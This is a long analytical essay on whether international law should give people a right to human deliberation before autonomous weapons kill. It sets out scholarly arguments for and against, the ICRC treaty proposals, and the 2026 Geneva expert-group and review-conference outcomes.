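Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could change the effect of the law without anyone breaking it. Suppose a hundred enemy soldiers, all lawful targets, come within range of a unit in one week. The unit shoots at sixty and lets the others go, sometimes out of pity and sometimes out of laziness. An autonomous weapon instructed to attack every lawful target would attack all hundred. The law permits all hundred attacks in both cases, but the weapon would carry out forty more of them. Whether more people would die overall also depends on how many mistakes the soldiers and the weapon make.

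Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom not to kill for its own sake as well as for the lives it may save. They think soldiers keep their humanity by being able to step outside the role war assigns them, and that people under attack need to believe their fate is not yet decided. Even a soldier who spares somebody on a whim shows that the outcome was not fixed.

This is hard to reconcile with Lieblich's argument. An official who gives a grant because he likes the applicant's face has abused his discretion, and administrative law would condemn him as well as the clerk who never read the letter. Lieblich wants somebody to weigh the case for good reasons, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky would require only that somebody be free to decide for any reason or none. A right to human deliberation has to include Lieblich's requirement, because someone who decides on a whim has not deliberated.

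The difference matters for software that recommends targets. Shany and Shereshevsky say their argument does not apply to such software, because the person who receives the recommendation can still refuse it. They add that an officer who trusts the software presumably trusts it to determine whether a target is lawful, which leaves her free to spare a lawful target. They explicitly mean a formal ability to choose, however much pressure she is under. An officer who approves a strike without examining the recommendation therefore meets their requirement but not Lieblich's.

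Shany and Shereshevsky attach two caveats to their case. A dramatic enough improvement on human performance could override it, but states would have to demonstrate that improvement before using the weapons, most naturally in their Article 36 weapon reviews. The case would also be weaker if engineers built a weapon that complied with the law and sometimes held its fire as a merciful soldier might. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a machine that copies human behaviour might also copy revenge. They add that programmed mercy would still follow set instructions, so it might save lives without restoring the choice not to kill.

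However, a weapon can use less force than the law allows without being merciful. A commander can restrict it to tanks and have it ignore people on foot, or switch it off when the enemy is retreating. The claim that these weapons apply all the force the law allows is therefore a prediction about how armies will use them, and it may be wrong. But such restrictions spare only the people whom someone thought of in advance. A rule against shooting people on foot would have spared Orwell's runner, but nobody would have written a rule to spare a man because he was holding up his trousers.

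### What the living lose

In his Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues that the harm falls on the people who use the weapons. He does not think a lawful killing by a machine violates the dignity of the person killed, because for him dignity depends on how people are treated while they live. He notes that international courts usually consider the right to life separately from degrading treatment. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for instance, held that murder in itself is not an outrage upon personal dignity.

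Saxon argues that the living bear the loss, because they hand over their responsibility to reason about one of the gravest decisions. People learn to judge by reflecting on what they and others have done. If weapons select and strike targets within microseconds, their users have no time for such reflection and, over the years, may lose the ability to step in when something goes wrong. Saxon therefore considers speed a greater threat than autonomy as such. He wants engineers to build weapons that depend on cooperation with a human operator and work slowly enough for that operator to think.

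Saxon takes seriously the reply that many soldiers would be glad to give up this responsibility. Soldiers who have killed may suffer from the memory for the rest of their lives, and some take out their bitterness on prisoners or civilians. Autonomous weapons could spare them some of this. Saxon still thinks soldiers should keep the responsibility outside exceptional cases, and he accepts that this may sometimes lead to more deaths. He sees no similar problem with autopilots, because keeping an aircraft at the right altitude seldom requires anyone to choose between conflicting values.

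On this view the officer has a right to think before she kills, but she cannot give it up. By Saxon's reasoning, she should not leave the decision to the weapon even if she is exhausted and would prefer to, so her freedom looks more like a duty. The reasoning also supports a power to refuse, since there is little point in reflecting on whether to kill somebody if the answer can only be yes. But it does not entitle her to refuse on a whim, and it gives the target no claim, since an officer who thinks carefully and then fires has kept her dignity.

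Saxon's concern is also largely about habits. An army that used autonomous weapons twice a year would hardly ruin its officers' judgement, but one that used them every day might. This is a reason to limit how much an army hands over to machines, but it does not show that every killing needs a human decision. His chapter on dignity draws mainly on philosophers such as Kant and Arendt, so it leaves open how quickly officers would lose their judgement.

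### Compassion, fear and revenge

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons make too much of mercy. Most modern killing happens at a distance, and a crew that fires a rocket at a target fifty miles away cannot see the people it might spare. Compassion also does not prevent mistakes. Heller cites an estimate that soldiers had misidentified the target in 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter sees no reason to pity him as a civilian. When soldiers kill civilians on purpose, compassion has failed to stop them. Heller thinks this happens far more often than soldiers disobeying an order to massacre people, and he notes that stress and anger affect how soldiers behave. Engineers might build a weapon that would not attack anyone it identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered it to.

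As for enemy soldiers, he cites figures from the Vietnam War according to which about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. He infers that the mere possibility of mercy is too slight to count against these weapons. But the figures measure how many soldiers fired at all, not how often those soldiers passed up a chance to fire. Orwell would have counted among the 90% if he had shot at anyone else that year, so we can't use the figures to estimate how common his kind of restraint is.

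Heller also doubts that such restraint is always good. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 saw a German soldier wandering about in the spring sunshine and decided to frighten him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to kill prisoners or Jews. Leveringhaus accepts that it may be wrong to show mercy to members of a militia who are about to commit a massacre, but thinks that occasional mercy will not stop an army from functioning. Heller replies that this is true only while mercy stays occasional, because the aggressor would win if many soldiers on the defending side refused to shoot.

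Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this dispute by defending choice rather than compassion. They don't fully succeed, because if an army relies on human choice, its soldiers will make cruel choices as well as kind ones, even though the law forbids the cruel ones.

A better answer is to give the human only a veto. Suppose the weapon can attack only people it has identified as lawful targets, and a person must also agree to each attack. If the software works as well as Heller expects, the operator can still spare a soldier out of mercy but cannot use the weapon to murder civilians out of anger. Fear or a desire for revenge may stop her from using the veto, but the result is then no worse than if the weapon had acted alone. The only part of Heller's objection left is that she may refuse too often or too late. An enemy who escapes because she hesitated may later kill others, as the sergeant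 at Anzio feared, and in fast fighting her own side may suffer while it waits for her answer.

### Soldiers under orders

A private in a firing line seldom feels free to hold his fire. His country's military law usually obliges him to obey lawful orders, and an order to shoot at enemy soldiers is normally lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for acts committed under severe pressure, so the law must assume that they can choose. This shows that soldiers are able to refuse, but not that they are entitled to. A soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order because he can go to prison for obeying it, but the same law would not have protected him if he had refused an order to shoot the man with the trousers.

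In practice, orders often leave some room for discretion. Saxon tells of a Prussian officer outside Paris in 1871 whose superiors had told him to have his men shoot at angry civilians as a last resort. He did not want to give that order, so he hit a few people with the flat of his sabre instead. Restraint can also come from higher up. After Confederate troops beat back the Union army at Fredericksburg in December 1862, they did not counter-attack, and one of their officers later explained that they did not want more bloodshed.

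A general who has seen enough killing can still decide not to launch an autonomous weapon, so the restraint shown at Fredericksburg would remain possible. But nobody would face particular people, as Orwell and the Prussian officer did, and find a reason to hold back. The weapon thus removes the discretion of the people closest to the target, which was already the smallest and least secure. Anyone who would ban a weapon to preserve that discretion should also want armies to protect a soldier who declines to shoot a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky do not propose this, and few commanders would welcome it.

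### Mercy that nobody can demand

Even if soldiers are free to show mercy, it does not follow that anyone has a right to it, because sparing someone who is entitled to be spared is not mercy. Orwell did not owe it to the runner to hold his fire, and would not have legally wronged him by shooting.

The grant example suggests a solution. The woman with the disabled son cannot demand the money, but she can demand that somebody consider giving it to her. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights similarly gives people sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon, which the state may refuse. A right to human deliberation could work the same way. It would entitle the target to have a person with the power to spare him consider doing so, though that person could still lawfully decide to kill him. The main difference is that a man under fire can't petition as a prisoner can, so the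 state would have to provide this consideration without being asked.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not by itself establish a right to human deliberation, because the freedom it defends, the freedom not to kill, belongs to the soldier. If a baker is free to give bread away, a hungry man may hope for some, but he has no right to have the shop employ a baker instead of a vending machine. They would answer that the target's hope of being spared is part of his dignity. But a man who can't tell whether a person controls the drone above him can hope in either case, and he may be equally mistaken in both.

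Turning this hope into a claim requires Lieblich's further step, that a state owes consideration to the people over whom it holds power. That step is most convincing for civilians who live at the mercy of a foreign army. The story of Orwell's runner makes the case from discretion attractive, but he was an enemy soldier in a war between two armed camps, and it is particularly hard to show that anyone owed such a person a decision.

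## The case against: the law asks for lawful results, whoever or whatever decides

Opponents of the right think that in war nobody owes anyone a human decision before using lethal force. On their view, the law limits whom attackers may aim at and how much harm they may do to civilians, and within those limits an army may divide the work between people and machines as it likes.

The argument developed in a dispute over *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because it thought they could not comply with the laws of war. Michael Schmitt, who taught law at the US Naval War College, replied a few months later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He and his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel, then expanded the reply in *Out of the Loop* (2013).

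### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt criticizes Human Rights Watch for confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful in itself, and nobody may use it even against soldiers. A soldier who shoots a civilian with an ordinary rifle is using a lawful weapon unlawfully. Apart from the weapons that particular treaties ban, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, if nobody can aim it at a military target, or if nobody can control its effects. The absence of a person at the moment of firing is not one of these grounds, and it does not change the wound a bullet makes.

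Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably. Schmitt considers Iraq's attacks on cities plainly unlawful but the missile itself lawful, because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful, provided its users send it only where there are no civilians, for example to attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. The weapon would have to stay inside that area. Schmitt and Thurnher add that its users should arguably also be able to limit how long it runs, because few places stay empty of civilians for ever.

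This refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is already illegal. It does little to refute a right to human deliberation, because a right can restrict how people use a lawful weapon. For example, civilians have a right not to be shot even though rifles are legal. Opponents of the right therefore also have to show that the rules on using weapons exclude it.

### When people make the judgement

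Proportionality is hard to automate because the military advantage of an attack changes with the situation. Destroying a tank that is firing on a commander's troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to weigh this advantage against civilian deaths, so they propose that a person weigh them beforehand. She might decide that in heavy fighting one civilian death per enemy tank is acceptable, and program the weapon to hold its fire if an attack would exceed that number. If the fighting has died down so much that no civilian death would be justified, she changes the setting or leaves the weapon behind.

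Schmitt and Thurnher treat doubt in a similar way. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but only if the doubt is strong enough to make a reasonable attacker "hesitate before attacking". On this reading, hesitation is already part of the law, though Almeida and his co-authors mean something different by the word. Here it sets the level of doubt at which the presumption applies, and an engineer could in theory turn that level into a number. A figure small enough to be a child makes it less likely that the target is a fighter, and a figure firing a weapon makes it more likely. This kind of hesitation protects only people who might be civilians, so attackers need not hesitate over a soldier whose status is clear.

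Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that people are never really "out of the loop", because they program the weapon, set its limits and decide when and where to launch it. The human judgement may come earlier than it used to. They concede that it can come too early. The longer a weapon operates after somebody last adjusted it, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the harder it becomes to defend her decision to launch it. A weapon that relies on a study of how people in a district move will go wrong when their habits change.

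This is close to the view Heyns held in 2017, that deliberation must occur somewhere in the process leading to an attack. Heyns and Schmitt and Thurnher still disagree about what is wrong with an outdated decision. Heyns holds that it wrongs the target, even a lawful one, while for Schmitt and Thurnher it matters because it makes unlawful harm more likely. They would therefore have no reason to object to an old decision about an enemy warship that is still at sea and still alone.

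Saying that the law requires lawful results is also slightly misleading. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, she has not broken the proportionality rule as long as five was not excessive. Her compliance depends on what she could reasonably expect when she decided. Somebody has to form that expectation, and Schmitt and Thurnher accept that this is a person. They deny only that she must form it at the moment of firing, or separately for each target.

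Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, goes further. In two 2020 articles, including *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*, he argues that no treaty rule requires human judgement and that states have not agreed on such a requirement. He holds that the legal test is whether the weapon selects and attacks its targets lawfully. He is right that no treaty states the requirement outright, but this is weak evidence against it, because the diplomats who wrote the main targeting rules in 1977 had little reason to specify that people would apply them.

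Some supporters of a ban rely on the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers them. Schmitt replies that the clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that so many treaties and customary rules now govern weapons that the clause will hardly ever make a weapon unlawful by itself.

### The duty to choose the less harmful weapon

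Schmitt's best argument rests on the rule about precautions. Attackers must choose the available weapon likely to do the least harm to civilians, provided they give up no military advantage by doing so. Suppose a commander can destroy a rocket launcher with a crew-guided missile, which she expects to kill five civilians, or with an autonomous drone, which she expects to kill two. Assume that neither number is excessive and that the drone is as likely to succeed. The rule then requires her to use the drone. If a treaty bans it, she may lawfully fire the missile, and three more civilians can be expected to die.

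Schmitt accepts that the rule also forbids the commander to use the autonomous weapon if a weapon under human control would harm fewer civilians, be as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk. That weapon may be the same drone with a person approving each strike. If her approval would prevent some mistakes and the attack can wait for it, Schmitt's reading of the law seems to require it. But the requirement would exist only for the sake of civilians and would give the enemy soldier no claim.

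An attack often cannot wait for a human decision. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a weapon that depends on an operator stops working when the enemy cuts its communications link, and may be too slow against an enemy whose weapons need no human approval. A right to a human decision before every strike would keep weapons from firing in these situations, when their users need them most.

In 2012, however, the US Defense Department accepted much of this disadvantage as policy. Its directive barred unmanned weapons that lost contact with their operators from choosing new targets, and barred human-supervised weapons from selecting people as targets, unless senior officials approved an exception. The department's decision to set these limits for itself suggests that armed forces can work with them, though a policy is easier to drop in an emergency than a treaty.

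### Heller's relative test

Schmitt argued that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had yet passed the design stage. By 2023, Heller could cite recent attacks in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh by armed forces using weapons with a fully autonomous mode. A general argument for waiting was no longer enough, and Heller's position includes a test for when a state may use such a weapon.

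Heller states it most clearly in a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would. Suppose a weapon mistakes four civilians in a hundred for fighters. It fails if soldiers in the same situation would mistake two, and passes if they would mistake six. Heller expects weapons to pass first in the air and at sea. They may need decades to pass in close fighting in a dense city, and may never do so.

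Heller is confident partly because many rules of war depend on facts that anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has privately decided not to fight, and one who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Soldiers may attack a tank even if it is carrying the wounded, as long as they respect proportionality. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks human soldiers can comply because of it. People are bad at reading one another's minds, so rules that depended on intentions would often fail in battle.

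This argument is persuasive for armies in uniform but weak where fighters dress as civilians and can be identified only by their conduct. In Asaro's example, a man who shoots at soldiers to protect his family looks just like a fighter. Heller concedes that some of these cases need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. If Lieblich is right that states will use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups, such cases will be common.

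Heller would also replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Together with the relative test, this means that people would decide before a weapon goes into battle whether it is good enough for that kind of fighting, and would not need to control the attack itself. They would judge a type of weapon for a type of setting. Nobody would have to consider the particular people whom the weapon later kills, which is what Asaro and Heyns object to.

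Certification would have to go beyond the weapon reviews that Article 36 already requires. Schmitt explains that reviewers ask whether a weapon would be lawful in its normal use, and generally leave out proportionality and precautions because these depend on the circumstances of an attack. Reviewers could therefore approve a weapon meant for empty desert without comparing its performance with that of soldiers in a town. Heller's test would require either a new kind of review or a much stricter Article 36 review.

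### The replies of 2025

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published a symposium on Heller's article. In their contribution, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic accuse him of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". Heller had cited a system that recognized objects with 94.78% accuracy, a figure they trace to the company's own material. The success rate of nearly 95% that he cited for spotting weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed guns in places like shopping malls and hotels.

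They would rather judge systems by how armies use them now. Their example is Project Maven, an American program that searches large amounts of data and proposes targets. Press reports say that a person using it may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

Schwarz and Renic also raise an objection that better technology would not remove. People made the laws of war for people, with human judgement and weakness in mind. A machine may detect the features of a human target, but it cannot understand what it means to kill a person, so they think it makes no sense to score soldiers and machines on the same scale.

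Bo (2025), a specialist in international criminal law, asks in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* what such a scale would measure. She notes that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and that military secrecy makes the comparison harder. States also have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable. She asks whether a weapon becomes indiscriminate when it is wrong 50% of the time, or 70%. Test results depend on a sample of data and may not hold in the next war. She adds that distinction and proportionality require somebody to evaluate a person or a building in context, beyond recognizing and classifying objects.

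Bo also thinks it is artificial to set humans against machines, since many states plan to combine them. People choose and label the data that train the software, and the software then shapes what officers see and decide. When civilians die, both the people and the software may have contributed to the error.

Heller concedes part of the charge of optimism, agreeing that company claims deserve distrust and that states must not leave the legal assessment to manufacturers. But he says his test does not depend on his forecast. In his view, if the weapons never match soldiers, states must not use them, and he would gladly join the campaign against them.

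He complains that his critics assert that the law requires judgement without explaining why. Telling a pickup truck from a tank is the same task for a soldier and a machine, and soldiers often get it wrong. His complaint is fair when it comes to identifying vehicles and uniforms. Proportionality is harder for his argument to deal with, and he says little about it in his reply. Schmitt and Thurnher, who also reject a ban, leave judgements of proportionality to a person for the foreseeable future.

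Heller's answer to Bo's point about benchmarks is only partly successful. He cites psychological studies of decisions under stress and extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But a soldier who shoots accurately may still have aimed at a civilian, and Heller admits that no experiment can fully reproduce combat. He also argues that the objection about testing applies to soldiers, since no army can train them for every situation or expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. Testing a machine does not require reproducing fear, because it has none. This shows that soldiers are unpredictable too, but not that they are less reliable than a given weapon, which Heller's own rule requires the state to show.

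Heller wants humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon. He accepts that automation bias is real, but points out that people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. His rule is sensible if we know how reliable the weapon is, but Bo doubts we can find that out.

Neither Bo nor Schwarz and Renic say whether they would accept an autonomous weapon that had proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Heller presses them to answer. If they would refuse it, they have to justify the additional deaths, and if they would accept it, they agree with him in principle and differ only about the likely facts. But his reply does not say who, apart from the state itself, would judge the state's evidence. A government that has paid for a weapon wants it to pass and controls most of the data, so requiring it to prove its case achieves little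 if it also decides whether it has done so.

### What the right would cost

Suppose that in a thousand strikes of a certain kind, soldiers would kill forty civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill thirty. An army that respected a right to human deliberation would have to use the soldiers, and ten more civilians would die. A person would have deliberated before attacking the lawful targets, but most of them would still be killed. Opponents conclude that the right would protect a procedure by forbidding the option that kills fewer civilians.

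This argument is strong where it applies, but that is less often than it first appears, because the machine has to do better than both soldiers and the same machine with a person who can stop it. If that person would catch fifteen of the machine's thirty mistakes, requiring her approval saves civilians.

The argument also does not support using a machine that is only as good as soldiers. Heller would let a state use one, although requiring a human decision would then cause no additional civilian deaths. Such a machine's advantages are its speed and the safety of the attacker's own troops. Schmitt rightly counts the troops' safety as a humanitarian gain, but the argument relies on gains for civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky would give up human control only for a dramatic improvement, so they and Heller disagree about any weapon that is at least as good as soldiers but not dramatically better.

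A treaty could meet much of the objection by suspending the right in any setting where a state had shown an independent body that leaving decisions to humans led to more civilian deaths. Heyns would have rejected this exception because he thought killing without a human decision was wrong even if it saved lives. People who want human deliberation mainly because they fear careless killing don't have that reason to reject it.

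The right might also put blame on the wrong person. Bo describes how airlines came to rely more on automated systems while responsibility for the flight remained with the pilot. An officer who must approve every strike could likewise be blamed for a software error that she had 45 seconds to find. Schmitt would hold responsible anyone who programmed the weapon to commit a crime or launched it among civilians it could not recognize, as well as commanders who knew and did nothing.

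The case against the right is weaker for policing because it relies on the law of armed conflict. Visible facts such as a uniform matter much less under the rules for police, which depend on the danger an individual poses. A machine might one day judge even that danger more accurately than an officer, and the argument about saving lives would then apply to policing too.

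## The middle position: a duty on states rather than a right of individuals

Even opponents of a ban, such as Schmitt and Thurnher, leave some judgements to people. Someone can want a binding rule that armies keep human judgement in the use of force without believing that armies owe this to the people they kill. On this view, an officer who launched a weapon at a lawful target without deliberating would break the rule but wrong nobody in particular.

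This position has a diplomatic advantage because governments can agree on the duty without agreeing on the reason for it. One government may care about the dignity of enemy soldiers, while another cares only about civilians. The main proposals in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would impose duties on states rather than grant rights to individuals.

### Why a duty may work better

Suppose an army is about to buy a drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on vehicles. The lawyers who review the purchase can reject it unless the operator can call off a dive. Instructors can make crews practise calling it off, and a commander's orders can confine each flight to one valley and forty minutes. All this happens before the drone has put anyone in danger. If the drone kills someone, a court that hears the family's claim two years later may change what the army does next time, but it cannot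 help the person who died. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), which brings together members of national parliaments, wants human control at every stage of a weapon's life, starting with its design and programming.

A duty on states can also apply when nobody is in a position to claim a right. In war, a dead man's relatives may not know which side killed him, let alone whether anyone deliberated first. But an army that skips a required review has broken its duty even if it never fires the weapon, and its own inspectors can object immediately. Some useful rules could hardly take the form of a personal right, because they cover weapons in storage, which threaten no particular person who could complain. Under the draft that the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva expert group, was discussing in December 2025, states would have had to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons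 that nobody could use lawfully. They could have kept a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards.

Rules for armies can also differ between weapons, and even between uses of one weapon. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compares two uses of a defensive system. When the system fires at incoming munitions, people can keep control through its design and by supervising it. When it fires back at the place the munitions came from, somebody must first understand the situation there and make a legal judgement, since the launcher may, for example, be next to a school. Courts could adapt a right to such differences too, so this reason is weaker than the others. But they would do so case by case, and a gunner needs to know the answer in advance.

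The main weakness of a duty is that the state that owes it usually checks its own compliance. Other governments seldom see the evidence and may not want a dispute over a foreigner's death. States are also not all bound by the same duties. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes weapon reviews a legal obligation for "many states". The United States and Türkiye are not among them because they never joined the protocol.

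A treaty duty can have practical consequences without giving anyone a claim. The protocol on mines and booby traps, an earlier addition to the convention under which the Geneva group meets, requires governments to take steps against violations, including criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill civilians in breach of its rules. An officer may go to prison under a national law that imposes these penalties, but the victims' families have no claim under the protocol.

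### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty with two bans and a set of restrictions. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after it is switched on. It argues that the rules on targeting presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and that nobody can make that judgement about a weapon whose behaviour they do not understand.

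The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target human beings. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to protected people, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons and that police would use them.

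Armed forces could still use other autonomous weapons, but only within limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They would have to keep the weapons away from civilians and supervise them closely enough to intervene. The targets would have to be military "by nature", like tanks, warships and radars, because other objects can stop being lawful targets before a weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it.

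The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect an infantryman more than a right to deliberation would. An army that respected the right could still kill him after deliberating, whereas the ban would stop it from using an autonomous weapon against him at all. But the ban would not protect a tank crew. An autonomous weapon could target the tank and kill the three or four people inside without anyone having considered them. Distinguishing between people and vehicles makes sense if the purpose is to prevent mistakes, since tanks are easier to recognise than fighters and seldom contain civilians. It does not make sense if every person is owed a human decision, because a soldier in a vehicle has the same dignity as one on foot.

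The ban would also not cover decision-support software. An officer could still hurriedly approve names from a list, because a person would formally select each target. A duty to use judgement would have to cover that software separately, and the Geneva talks do not deal with it.

### Principles and policies that bind nobody else

States have found it easier to agree on language that creates no new obligations. The Geneva talks began as informal meetings in 2014, and in 2016 the convention's members set up the formal expert group, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One keeps humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for human-machine interaction that ensures compliance with the law, but lets it take various forms and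 occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could therefore claim to follow the principles even if its people make their last decision when they program the weapon.

The United States' 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *A human touch* (Saxon 2014) uses the phrase in its subtitle. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, and American officials have long argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive also concerns what a design allows, so an operator who could exercise judgement but fails to do so has not made the design unlawful, although she may have broken other rules.

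The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. The directive remains an internal instruction, so a later secretary of defence could cancel or rewrite it without Congress's approval. Neither a foreign government nor the family of someone killed by the weapon could take a breach to court.

### What the Geneva group agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the expert group ended three years of work by adopting a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them at a meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people are to exercise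 both.

It is not completely clear who must be in control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group three days before the group finished, strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both judgment and control. The phrase that the chair and Türkiye used has "human" only before "judgment", so a government might argue that software may exercise control as long as a person makes the judgment. Human Rights Watch, however, reads the final report as affirming human control as well.

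The draft the group was discussing that week was more specific about people's tasks. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon so that a human could assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. Armed forces would restrict the type of target and the time, area, scale and number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate or otherwise neutralise the weapon. The draft assigns humans decisions about the whole operation, but not about each person who might die.

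The elements do not appear to specify when the judgement must take place either. In 2025 the chair had asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise it beforehand, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. On the last evening, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control in every phase of use. It added that a weapon could still perform autonomous functions, such as navigating and protecting itself, within limits that a human had authorised earlier, and Schmitt and Thurnher could accept both points.

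Late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, as well as the demand that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

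In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explains that he amended a paragraph to require only that a weapon "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. He used the same words when he presented the final elements. This smaller change matters a good deal for deliberation, because an army could meet the requirement with a good manual even if nobody on duty had read it.

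The most important deletion for an individual right concerns human rights law. The draft had referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), which Human Rights Watch welcomed because it left room for human rights. Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only humanitarian law. The chair's phrase about the law "applicable in armed conflict" might leave a little room for human rights law, which also applies there. But the elements that the chair, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch describe all concern what states and their armed forces must do, and none gives an individual a right.

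They may not even create new duties for states. According to the United Nations transcript, France reminded the group on 3 September that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that delegations were neither codifying nor developing international law. The chair had already removed the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. A commentary by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law.

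### The November conference and the General Assembly

The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 members, but this majority was not enough because the conference decides by consensus.

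Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, describes an American working paper of 4 November that instead proposed five more years of expert meetings, followed by a nonbinding instrument. The United States argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules more quickly as technology changes, that a treaty would create a separate regime for the countries that ratified it, and that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. The argument about speed is reasonable for technical standards, which may be out of date in three years, but less convincing for a rule that a person must judge an attack, because that rule does not depend on any particular technology.

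At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law, according to the United Nations transcript, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia thus accepts something close to a duty of human control, but a breach would be hard to show because each state would decide what its own duty required.

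Other governments wanted more, though not all of them asked for a treaty. Austria told the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and stay within humanitarian law, while China asked for one that everybody could accept. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee that would handle the subject at the conference, called the group's report a solid foundation for future work.

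The conference went badly from the first day. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and that the delegates never formally adopted an agenda. After talks through the last night, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf says that they avoided the word "negotiate", and that Russia insisted on leaving out "prohibitions and restrictions".

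The new mandate is still a small step forward. Under the old one, the experts only had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). They now have to produce the instrument itself, but it may be a political declaration, and any member can still block it.

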